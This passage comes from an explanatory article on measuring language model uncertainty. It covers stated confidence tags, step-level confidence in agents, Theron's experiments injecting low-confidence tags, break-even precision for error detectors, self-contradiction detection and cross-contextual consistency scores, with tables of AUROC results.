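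Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from a measure based on the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format. Cacioli chose this change after seeing the first result, so the new result is exploratory and needs replication.

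Even in the successful version, the tag was nearly a yes-or-no judgment. Of the 1,000 test answers, 494 had a confidence of 5% and 498 had 95%. About 22% of the first group and 77% of the second were right. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would fix the calibration, but the tag would still not distinguish among answers within each group.

Accuracy on trivia again fell, to 49.7%. The drop was almost the same with and without the filter, so the wrong answers in the second training set are unlikely to be the main cause. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 54% to 77% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. That comparison is less reliable because software could read only 66 of the shuffled model's 498 answers.

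Cacioli describes the method as distilling the model's agreement with itself, but the targets depend on the answer key. Ten identical wrong answers count as zero, even though they agree perfectly. This count of correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, but a deployed system could not match that figure because it would have no answer key. Agreement among answers, measured without the key, is a separate signal and a serious alternative to stated confidence.

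## Confidence tags at each step of reasoning

A confidence tag at the end of a long solution comes too late to stop a mistake in the middle. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model works through a task over many turns using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed two small models through ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has 50 steps to complete a chore. In episodes with an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 10% and 8% of those episodes, respectively, succeeded. The agents often undid the damage, but by then they had too few steps left to finish the chore.

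Agent builders therefore ask for a confidence tag after every step, hoping that the stated confidence will drop when something goes wrong. In the system that Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the agent writes a confidence score and a short explanation with each action. Both stay in its history, where they can influence later steps. If the score is below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders the action. Other systems give a web agent more computing time when its confidence is low. Keeping the tags in the history requires no extra calls to the model, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

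### Step confidence and on-track confidence

A tag after a step can refer to that step or to everything up to that point. Step confidence is the stated chance that the step itself is right. On-track confidence is the stated chance that all steps so far are right. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked for both, with a frame much like this one:

```
Step 1: [reasoning]
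[Step confidence: chance that this step, taken on its own, is correct]
[On-track: chance that all steps so far, including this one, are correct]
```

Suppose that $c_i$ is the chance that step $i$ is right if all the earlier steps are right. The chance $g_k$ that the first $k$ steps are all right is then the product

$$g_k = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k.$$

If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of ten reasoning steps, its confidence that the reasoning is still on track should fall from 95% after the first step to about 60% after the tenth ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), even if it detects no errors.

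Multiplying the confidence figures for each step is only guaranteed to give the chance that all the steps are right if each figure is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. Lin, Lan and colleagues show this with a coin. If two steps both succeed only when the same coin lands heads, the chance that both succeed is 50%, but the product is 25%. If one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, they never both succeed, but the product is still 25%. For ten steps that each have a 95% chance when considered alone, the chance that all are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. In ALFWorld, multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rates on the first 20 steps gave 49%, but all 20 steps were right in 62% of cases.

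The four models that Theron tested mostly gave the same number for step confidence and on-track confidence. At the first error in a solution, their on-track confidence was on average no more than half a point below their step confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's on-track confidence was 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences. For the other three models the excess was under 2 points, but only because their step confidences were so close to 100% that the product hardly fell.

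Theron's prompt asked about each step "taken on its own", so repeating the step figure in the on-track field does not break the rules of probability. But the repeated figure would be correct only if all the errors fell in the same few solutions. The models more likely treated the on-track field as a duplicate of the step field.

### What the tags showed at the first error

Theron's study, published in October 2026, is the most detailed test of whether the confidence in these tags drops when a model makes a mistake. It used four open-weight models. The largest was Phi-4, with 14.7 billion parameters, and the others were Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model made eight attempts at each of 400 or 550 problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, for 15,200 attempts in total.

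Theron discarded attempts that broke the format, then kept only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. A model that sometimes solves a problem could in principle have corrected its failures on it. This left 3,873 attempts, of which 2,017 contained an error. For Phi-4, only 25 problems qualified. The study therefore tests whether tags help within problems of middling difficulty, and cannot show whether they separate easy problems from ones a model almost never solves.

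To locate the errors, Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge. It received the problem, a reference solution and the model's steps with all tags removed, and had to name the earliest wrong step. A step that followed correctly from an earlier wrong result did not count as an error. Theron first tested the judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first mistake. Of the 100 faulty solutions, it identified the exact step in 85 and came within one step in 94. It correctly found no error in 97 of the 100 sound solutions.

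Theron also checked 30 attempts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed on the exact step in 28. All 30 came from Qwen and Llama and had wrong final answers, so this check provides little evidence about the other two models. But small mistakes in locating errors would not change the main result, because average confidence was almost the same one step earlier and one step later.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
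|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| On-track confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| On-track confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First errors with a drop of 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matched sound steps with such a drop | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

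On-track confidence at the first error was between 95.1% and 99.9%, close to its level in solutions without any error. Llama's tags did carry a weak signal, since a drop of at least 10 points in on-track confidence was about twice as common at its errors as at correct steps, but more than 91% of its errors came with no such drop.

Theron had also suspected that after confidence dropped at an error, it would recover unusually fast and hide the problem. The results showed no sign of this, but the models produced only 117 drops to analyse, three quarters of them from Llama.

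### Why step number needs a control

Theron measured discrimination by labelling every step from the first error onwards as off track and asking whether those steps had lower confidence. Under this labelling, late steps are off track more often than early ones, so a tag that simply declines as the solution gets longer will look informative.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two of ten solutions are off track by step 2 and six by step 6, and the model writes 95% at step 2 and 90% at step 6 in every solution. Pairing each of the 12 on-track steps with each of the 8 off-track steps gives 96 pairs. The on-track step has the higher confidence in 48 pairs, the two are tied in 40, and the off-track step is higher in 8. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 68/96, or 0.71, even though sound and faulty solutions have the same tag at each step.

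In the real data, step number alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model. On-track confidence reached only 0.50 to 0.60. To remove the effect of position, Theron compared steps only with others of the same number and then averaged the results:

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
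| On-track confidence, all steps together | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
| On-track confidence, within each position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The control lowered Llama's score but raised Qwen's. Qwen tended to become slightly more confident over successive steps, which probably hid a weak signal when Theron pooled all the steps. Both scores remain close to chance. Step confidence did no better, ranging from 0.500 to 0.552.

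Other evidence suggests that the written percentage is not the only problem. In one test, *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) compared only the first wrong step with correct ones, using P(True) instead of a written percentage. AUROC was about 0.51, close to the chance level of 0.5, for each of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

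A baseline for agents must also use only information available when it makes a prediction. In one experiment by Lin, Lan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. It succeeded in 77% of runs that took three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the run's final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but a program monitoring a run can't use the final length because the run hasn't finished.

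### Changing the tag changes what follows

In the second half of the study, Theron tested whether the tags influence later steps. Theron cut faulty solutions off just after the text of the first wrong step, inserted new tags that both showed 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. A second version of the prompt added a rule that the model should re-examine its earlier steps if the on-track figure was below 50%. Each model had 80 faulty solutions, except Phi-4, which had 25, and continued each one eight times under each condition. The table shows how many continuations reached the right answer.

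| | 95% tags | 10% tags | 95% tags with rule | 10% tags with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 23.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 3.5% | 38.5% |

Without the rule, 10% tags led to between 3.7 and 22.5 points more corrections than 95% tags. The two conditions differed only in the number, so the number caused the improvement. A sentence saying that the step contained an error worked even better. Most continuations still failed in every condition, so doubt made the models recheck their work more reliably than it led them to the right answer.

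The same low-confidence tags reduced accuracy when the solution contained no errors. Theron inserted the tags into error-free solutions at similar depths and counted how many still ended correctly. For Llama, the share that did fell from 81.8% with 95% tags to 68.8% with 10% tags. With the rule in the prompt, it fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

Theron also counted continuations with words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate", which usually meant that the model was reconsidering. Combined with the rule, 10% tags led the models to use such words about equally often after wrong steps and sound ones: in 92.3% and 91.7% of continuations for Llama, 83.5% in both cases for Phi-4, and 46.7% and 42.0% for Qwen.

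Qwen did not follow the rule precisely. It reconsidered about as often at 50% as at 10%, although the rule applied only below 50%. It seems to have treated any fairly low number as a cue for doubt.

A tag can therefore affect later text even if it contains no information about the step it follows. The 10% came from Theron's software, not from any estimate by the model, yet it changed what the model wrote next. An agent that becomes more careful after a low tag is responding to the text in its history, so its caution is not evidence that the tag was accurate. An inaccurate low tag can also do damage, because the model will act on it.

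### How accurate an outside error detector must be

The models corrected more errors when the doubt came from outside the model, so Theron suggests using a separate error detector to insert low-confidence tags. Whether this helps depends on the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are wrong.

Call the precision $\pi$. Let $G$ be the gain in accuracy when a low tag lands on a wrong step, and $L$ the loss when it lands on a sound one. The expected change per flag is

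$$\Delta = \pi G - (1-\pi)L.$$

The change is zero when $\pi G = (1-\pi)L$. Solving for $\pi$ gives the break-even precision:

$$\pi^* = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For Llama without the rule, $G$ was 10.2 points and $L$ was 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0/23.2, or 56%. A detector with 40% precision would lower accuracy by about 3.7 points per flag (0.4 × 10.2 − 0.6 × 13.0). One with 70% precision would raise it by about 3.2 points (0.7 × 10.2 − 0.3 × 13.0).

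| | Gain on wrong steps | Loss on sound steps | Break-even precision | Break-even with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% | 20.5% |

The low figure for Phi-4 with the rule is uncertain because it is based on only 18 sound solutions, and the loss on them could be due to chance.

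By the same formula, Llama's own drops in confidence would make a poor detector, even though they were twice as common at errors. If one step in five is a first error, drops would flag 8.7% of the first errors and 4.1% of the other steps. Only about 35% of the flagged steps would then be wrong, well below the 56% needed to break even.

Theron's thresholds are probably too lenient for some models, because they come from comparing 10% tags with 95% tags. In practice, a step that isn't flagged keeps the model's own tag. Llama corrected 13.4% of its errors with its own tags, so the 10% tag gained only 7.4 points. There are no matching figures for sound steps, but if the loss stayed at 13.0 points, the break-even precision would rise to about 64%.

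If a detector checks every step and has a 5% false alarm rate per step, the chance that it passes five sound steps without a false alarm is $0.95^5$, or 77%. Theron overstates the loss by counting the remaining 23% as lost accuracy, because most solutions stay correct after an unnecessary warning. If each false alarm lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points, the expected loss over five steps would be about 3 points.

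Similar trade-offs appear in other experiments. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without an intervention. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, intervening rescued 7 tasks that would have failed and broke 11 that would have succeeded. By the paper's calculation, intervening with a GLM model would help overall if the agent failed on more than 74% of tasks. That agent failed on 85%, and the interventions helped or made no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used a detector based on a model's activations to trigger requests that the model recheck its work. These requests broke right solutions about as often as they rescued wrong ones.

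### Reasoning models and longer tasks

The models in Theron's study are small by current standards, and none was trained specifically for long reasoning. The tasks were all mathematics, the study used one format of written percentages, and the interventions always changed both tags together. No comparable study has yet located first errors and controlled for step number in a frontier reasoning model. The closest tests have the model predict something different.

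Goel and colleagues included one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. They planted a wrong result in an early step of an arithmetic problem and asked for confidence later. Here too the models' tags collapsed to two extreme values, and the answers in both groups were wrong about equally often. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report slightly lower average confidence for wrong chains of reasoning (4.55 out of 5) than for right ones (4.87).

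Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested larger models on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. After every tool call, they asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed. This differs from confidence that the agent is on track, because an agent can make a mistake and still recover. The ten models included four with reasoning switched on: o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

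All ten models were overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Their forecasts grew more informative at first, because confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Confidence then rose slowly on the failing tasks as well, and AUROC fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked, but GPT-5.1 with reasoning did not.

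Lin, Lan and colleagues compared such forecasts with step number and found that the results varied by model and task. On ALFWorld, step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the model's own forecast reached only 0.533. Llama-3.1-8B's forecast scored 0.293, so higher confidence predicted failure. On HotpotQA, forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model they tested, ranked successful runs above failed ones clearly better than step number did, though step number was no better than chance because the runs averaged only 2.7 steps. Gemini was still overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early in the runs. These results suggest that tags from stronger models need not be near chance, but they do not show that Gemini's confidence falls when it makes a mistake.

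The most favourable results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system, which reconsiders actions with low confidence, raised success on ALFWorld from 63.6% to 74.3%. It turned 14.3% of tasks from failures into successes and 3.6% from successes into failures. The paper describes these figures as shares of failures and successes, but they account for the rise only as shares of all tasks. However, the system also samples three alternatives whenever it reconsiders. None of the four comparison methods spent the same effort on randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much the tags themselves contributed.

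Even without this system, the confidence that agents stated at their last step predicted success on ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.913, though by then an agent has seen most of what happened. The lowest confidence stated at any step, which should reflect a mistake along the way, had an AUROC of only 0.667. Zhang and colleagues add that stated confidence tracks correctness less closely in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

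Timing may matter as well as model size. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, asked five models for their confidence once, after showing them the whole record of a task up to the agent's final action. In most of their settings, this was the best of the methods that need little computation. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) also reports that scoring individual steps generally improved error detection in dialogues and tasks with tools. Theron did not test a separate review of the same steps, so it is unclear whether those models could not recognise their errors or only failed to flag them while writing.

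Reasoning models are also harder to assess because they often do much of their work in hidden text before the first visible step, and may already have found and fixed mistakes there. A tag on a visible step would then rate what remains after those corrections. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) called for benchmarks that measure the calibration of reasoning models at intermediate steps. Such a benchmark would need to mark errors in the reasoning and compare tags at the same depth, because final success alone would not provide either kind of evidence.

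## Finding contradictions in a model's answers

The confidence tags described so far were often a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Contradictions provide a different kind of evidence, because contradictory statements cannot all be true. If a model writes that a researcher was born in 1955 and elsewhere that he was born in 1960, a reader can tell without looking up the date that at least one statement is false.

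When a model contradicts itself, both statements are often false. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) found that neither statement was true in 63.1% of the contradictory pairs collected from ChatGPT. At most one was true in the other 36.9%, so a reader who picked one statement at random from each pair would have been right no more than about 18% of the time. A contradiction is therefore a reason to doubt both statements, and can't be used to decide which one to keep.

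Agreement offers no such guarantee. A model that gives the same wrong birth year twenty times never contradicts itself. A simple inequality captures the difference. Sort a model's statements into pairs about the same facts, with each statement in exactly one pair, and let $d$ be the share of pairs that conflict. Each of those pairs contains at least one false statement, so the share of false statements, $e$, satisfies

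$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

Contradictions can set only a minimum for a model's error rate, $e$. If 20% of the pairs conflict, at least 10% of the statements are false. If no pairs conflict, $e$ could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### What counts as a contradiction

Two statements contradict each other if they are about the same thing, under the same conditions, and cannot both be true. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the answer leave the conflict unresolved. An answer that gives a journey time as 145 minutes, notes the mistake and changes the figure to 155 therefore contains no contradiction, because it has withdrawn the first claim.

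Ignoring any of these requirements leads to false alarms. "The PlayStation 4 is an eighth-generation console" and "The PlayStation 4 is the fourth PlayStation" contain different numbers, but both are true because the first refers to generations of consoles from all manufacturers and the second only to Sony's. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, ChatGPT confused the two, placing the console in the eighth generation of the PlayStation series in one sentence and in the fourth in another. Those sentences do contradict each other, because both numbers refer to the PlayStation series.

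In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave moral dilemmas to three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). They asked three versions of each question within one ethical school, such as utilitarianism, then translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction, depending on the school and scenario. But the versions also differed slightly in moral tension, so a model that changed its judgement may have been responding to a real difference between the questions. Each scenario also had only three pairs of answers, so changing one answer can change the rate a lot.

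A frame built on the strict definition could read as follows.

```
Look for two statements in the answer below that are about the same
thing, under the same conditions, and cannot both be true. Ignore any
statement that the answer later withdraws.
```

[Statement 1: exact words, or "none"]
[Statement 2: exact words, or "none"]
[Conflict: why both cannot be true, or "none"]
```

If a prompt asks the model to quote contradictory statements word for word, software can check that both appear in the answer, but not that they conflict. The model can still write "none" when its answer contains a contradiction.

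### Asking a model to flag a contradiction

Models differ widely in how often they notice a conflict. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) described fictional maps in which the stated positions of objects could not all hold. A simple example would be a map in which A lies west of B, B west of C, and C west of A. They asked models how two of the objects were placed relative to each other, and told them to write "INCONSISTENT" if the information contained a contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 samples and o4-mini in 99%.

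Models trained to reason at length generally did better, but their scores varied. o1-mini scored 91%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored only 58%. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, scored 38%, and Llama 3 8B scored 9%.

The study reports no matching test on consistent maps, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A model that wrote "INCONSISTENT" every time would have scored 100%. The 380 samples could also all be questions about a single contradictory map, since the study's fictional map has 20 objects, which make exactly 380 ordered pairs.

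In November 2026, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on contradictory rules. A shortened version of their puzzle, with letters in place of the random names they used, looks like this:

```
If A then B. If B then C. If C then D.
A holds.
C is false.
Is D true? Answer True, False or Indeterminate.
```

The rules lead from A to B and from B to C, so C must be true, but another line lists C as false. In the benchmark, the correct answer is "Indeterminate". The actual chains had five steps, and the problems also included at least one irrelevant rule.

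The seven instruction-tuned models, which give short direct answers, almost never chose it. Gemma 3 27B failed all 320 trials, and Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, succeeded in one of 320. The five smaller ones failed all 40 of theirs. None of the nine reasoning-tuned models reached the benchmark's 95% reliability threshold, and the best of those with a full set of trials scored 72.5%. Yet most of the 16 models could follow a chain of 128 rules without error when none of the rules conflicted.

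For several reasoning-tuned models, it mattered where the contradictory line appeared. Each figure below comes from only 20 trials.

| Model | Contradiction before the chain | Contradiction after the chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% |

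The models in the first four rows did much better when the conflict was close to the question. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, did better when the conflict came first, so there is no general rule about where to put a suspect statement.

### Why the scores differ so much

The wording of the request is probably part of the explanation. Lin, Tao and colleagues told the models how to report an inconsistency. Islam and colleagues offered "Indeterminate" as an option but did not say that it covered conflicting rules. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer to their puzzle. "True" was also the correct answer to every question in the benchmark's other two parts, so a model that tended to answer "True" would do well on those parts and fail this one. The near-zero scores show that these models did not use the label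 as the benchmark intended, but not whether the conflict was detectable in their activations.

Output length may also matter, since the instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, compared with 6,144 or 8,192 for the reasoning-tuned ones. But length cannot explain the whole difference, because the 2025 map prompt invited every model to work step by step and GPT-4o still flagged only 15% of cases.

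In both tests, a model can also miss the conflict because it doesn't need to check the contradictory statement to reach an answer. It can follow the chain from A to D without using the line that denies C, and it can compare two places on a map as soon as it finds one route between them. Training for long reasoning may make such checks more common, but DeepSeek-R1's score of 58% suggests that it doesn't ensure them. Similarly, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B scored 0%, and a reasoning-tuned version scored only 7.5%.

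Neither study isolates these causes. To do so, a study would need to test every model on the same premises with and without a conflict, give clear instructions for reporting a conflict, and set the same output limit for all models.

### A newer model on documents with and without contradictions

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 891 documents from ContraDoc, a collection of news, encyclopedia articles and stories. People had planted a contradiction in 449 of the documents, and the other 442 had none. The prompt defined internal inconsistency, told the model not to count ordinary factual errors, and asked for a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 13% of the documents that had none.

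The model's flags are less useful when contradictions are rare. If 100 of 1,000 documents contained one, the model would flag 69 of them at these rates, along with 117 of the 900 sound documents, so only 37% of its flags would be right. In the test, where half of the documents had contradictions, about 84% of its flags were right.

GPT-6 Sol did worse on step-by-step reasoning, where it missed 63% of 89 contradictory examples and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. The labels for that set also cover incoherent reasoning, so some of the misses may not be strict contradictions.

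The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts to check. Across the five kinds of error in the study, 69% of its wrong verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 90%.

Some contradictions are also much harder to spot than others. A cheaper model from Perplexity, which returns only a verdict and a probability, caught 91% of the contradictions created by adding a sentence but 32% of those created by replacing one. An added sentence can contradict a statement that is still in the text, whereas a replacement removes the original statement and may conflict only with what the rest of the document implies.

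### Trigger, detect and revise

The direct request is limited because many errors don't conflict with anything else in the same answer. A biography, for example, normally gives the birth date only once. Mündler and colleagues therefore had the model write a second sentence about the same fact and compared the two. They call the three steps of their method trigger, detect and revise.

Their main example is a ChatGPT description of William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher. After an opening sentence about his field, ChatGPT wrote, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."

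1. **Trigger.** A small extraction program turns the sentence into a subject, a relation and an object. The next prompt gives ChatGPT the start of the description again, with the subject and relation filled in ("He; was born") but the object left blank. ChatGPT writes a new sentence, which puts the birth in 1960.
2. **Detect.** Another prompt shows both sentences and asks whether they are contradictory. The model first explains its reasoning and then answers yes or no. Here it correctly answers yes.
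3. **Revise.** A last prompt asks the model to remove the conflicting information and keep everything else. The revised sentence says only that Freeman was born in the United States.

Freeman was born in 1957, according to the Wikipedia page the researchers consulted, so both dates were wrong. Deleting the date made the sentence true, which choosing either date could not have done.

The trigger step works mainly because of its matched context. If the prompt asked ChatGPT to rephrase its sentence, the model would probably repeat 1955, and if it only asked for a continuation, the next sentence might be about Freeman's job. The blank keeps the subject and the relation fixed but allows a different date. The fill-in-the-blank prompt clearly outperformed both alternatives.

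The method runs through the text three times and then deletes any sentence that still conflicts with its alternative.

These results apply to models from 2023. The researchers generated 360 descriptions of 30 people, places and other subjects. They triggered a contradiction for 17.7% of the sentences from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 15.7% from GPT-4, 19.0% from Llama 2 70B and 22.9% from Vicuna 13B. People could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so the method found some errors that looking up sources would have missed.

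They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged pairs that really conflict) and recall $R$ (the share of conflicting pairs that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

ChatGPT detected contradictions with an F1 of around 80% in sentences from all four models. On its own sentences, it had a precision of 84.2% and a recall of 83.2%, for an F1 of 83.7%. Vicuna 13B had a precision of 90.0% but a recall of only 25.1%, so it missed about three quarters of the contradictions.

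These scores measure how well the detector judged pairs of sentences, not the share of all factual errors that the method finds. If ChatGPT had repeated the wrong date, 1955, in the trigger step, the pair would have contained no contradiction to detect. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can be consistently wrong.

The revision step removed 89.5% of ChatGPT's contradictions, and the number of informative sentences stayed about the same. A sentence counted as informative if it triggered no contradiction, so the remaining sentences could still be false.

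The method is also expensive. Descriptions averaged 259 tokens. Checking one took about 20,000 tokens, or 79 times as many, and checking and revising it took 90 times as many. At 2023 prices, that came to four or five cents per description.

GPT-6 Sol's results on ContraDoc correspond to an F1 of about 76%, slightly below ChatGPT's 2023 score. ChatGPT received two short sentences side by side, while GPT-6 Sol had to search a whole document for the conflict and could not explain its reasoning first, so the lower score doesn't mean that detection has become worse. In the 2023 experiments, asking for an explanation before the verdict worked better than the other prompts the researchers tried.

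No study described here has repeated the 17.7% measurement on a current model. The closest recent figures come from Wang and colleagues, who counted contradictions within single answers, without prompting the model to write a second sentence. They tested 25 models, each with and without a separate reasoning phase, on 2,415 questions about images. They had selected the questions to provoke faulty answers.

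| Model | Answers with a contradiction, no reasoning phase | With a reasoning phase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91% | 0.17% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.62% | 3.11% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |

Open contradictions within an answer were rare in the stronger models. But another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, counted them, and when people checked its labels on a separate set of 2,500 answers, only 53.7% of the contradictions it had flagged were real. That set deliberately included many disputed cases, so the model's precision on ordinary answers may be higher. The count also leaves out most contradictions inside reasoning that leaked into the answer, because the study recorded those as a different fault. These problems are too small to explain the gap between the smallest model and the rest, but differences of less than a point between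 strong models mean little.

### Comparing answers across repetitions, rewordings and contexts

Software can compare whole answers instead of single sentences. The simplest way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree. A second method rewords the question each time, but rewording can accidentally change the meaning, and the answers may then differ without contradicting each other.

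In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) proposed a third method, which puts a neutral sentence before the question and leaves the question unchanged. For example, before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The sentence is on the same topic but doesn't help with the answer, so a model that knows the answer should still give the same one.

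They call the resulting score Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. Let $P(Y \mid x)$ be the distribution of a model's answers to question $x$ alone, and let $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$ be the distribution when a sentence from a set of neutral contexts $\mathcal{E}$ comes first. Then

$$\mathrm{C3}(x) = 1 - \tilde{D}\bigl(P(Y \mid x),\, P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde{D}$ is a measure of the distance between the two distributions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the added sentences hardly changed the answers.

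Suppose a model answers a question about a date 30 times and writes "1912" 24 times and "1914" 6 times. When neutral sentences precede the question, it writes "1912" 12 times and "1914" 18 times. The share of "1912" falls from 80% to 40%, and that of "1914" rises from 20% to 60%. Half the sum of the two changes, a simple measure of distance, is 0.4, so C3 is 0.6. Wu and colleagues mainly used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which can also compare free text by how similar the answers are. A simpler distance preserved most of the signal.

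The method depends on the neutral sentences being neutral, which the researchers checked in several ways. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences, and software discarded any that were too similar to one already chosen. On a set of statistics questions, adding the sentences did not systematically change the number of right answers in any of 26 models. The researchers note that an average like this can't show that every sentence was neutral. A sentence that hints at the wrong answer would lower C3 even if the model knew the right one.

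The table gives AUROC, averaged over 16 models, on six sets of tasks.

| Task | Stated confidence | Repetition | Rewording | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
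| CommonsenseQA | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

C3 had the highest score on every task, but most of its advantage over stated confidence comes from sampling more than one answer. On SimpleQA, repetition alone raised AUROC by 0.302, and C3 added another 0.031. Rewording did slightly worse than plain repetition on all six tasks, so it took extra work without making errors easier to find.

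Stated confidence was close to chance in this comparison, whose 16 models include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small Llama and Gemma models. That won't be true of every model. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence, for example, reached 0.806 on MMLU in Cacioli's atlas. Sampling may therefore improve much less on a recent model's confidence tags, but the 16-model study did not test C3 on Opus 4.6.

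Scores also varied widely between models. On the statistics questions, C3 reached 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.753 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.493 for GPT-4.1 nano. It beat plain repetition for 12 of the 16 models. For GPT-4.1 mini, stated confidence scored 0.592, higher than both C3 (0.521) and repetition (0.536).

The scores on statistics are low because neither repeating a question nor changing its context can expose a wrong answer that never changes. When Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by accuracy and C3, they found a large cluster of statistics questions that the models answered wrongly and consistently. They attribute these errors to misconceptions that several models share.

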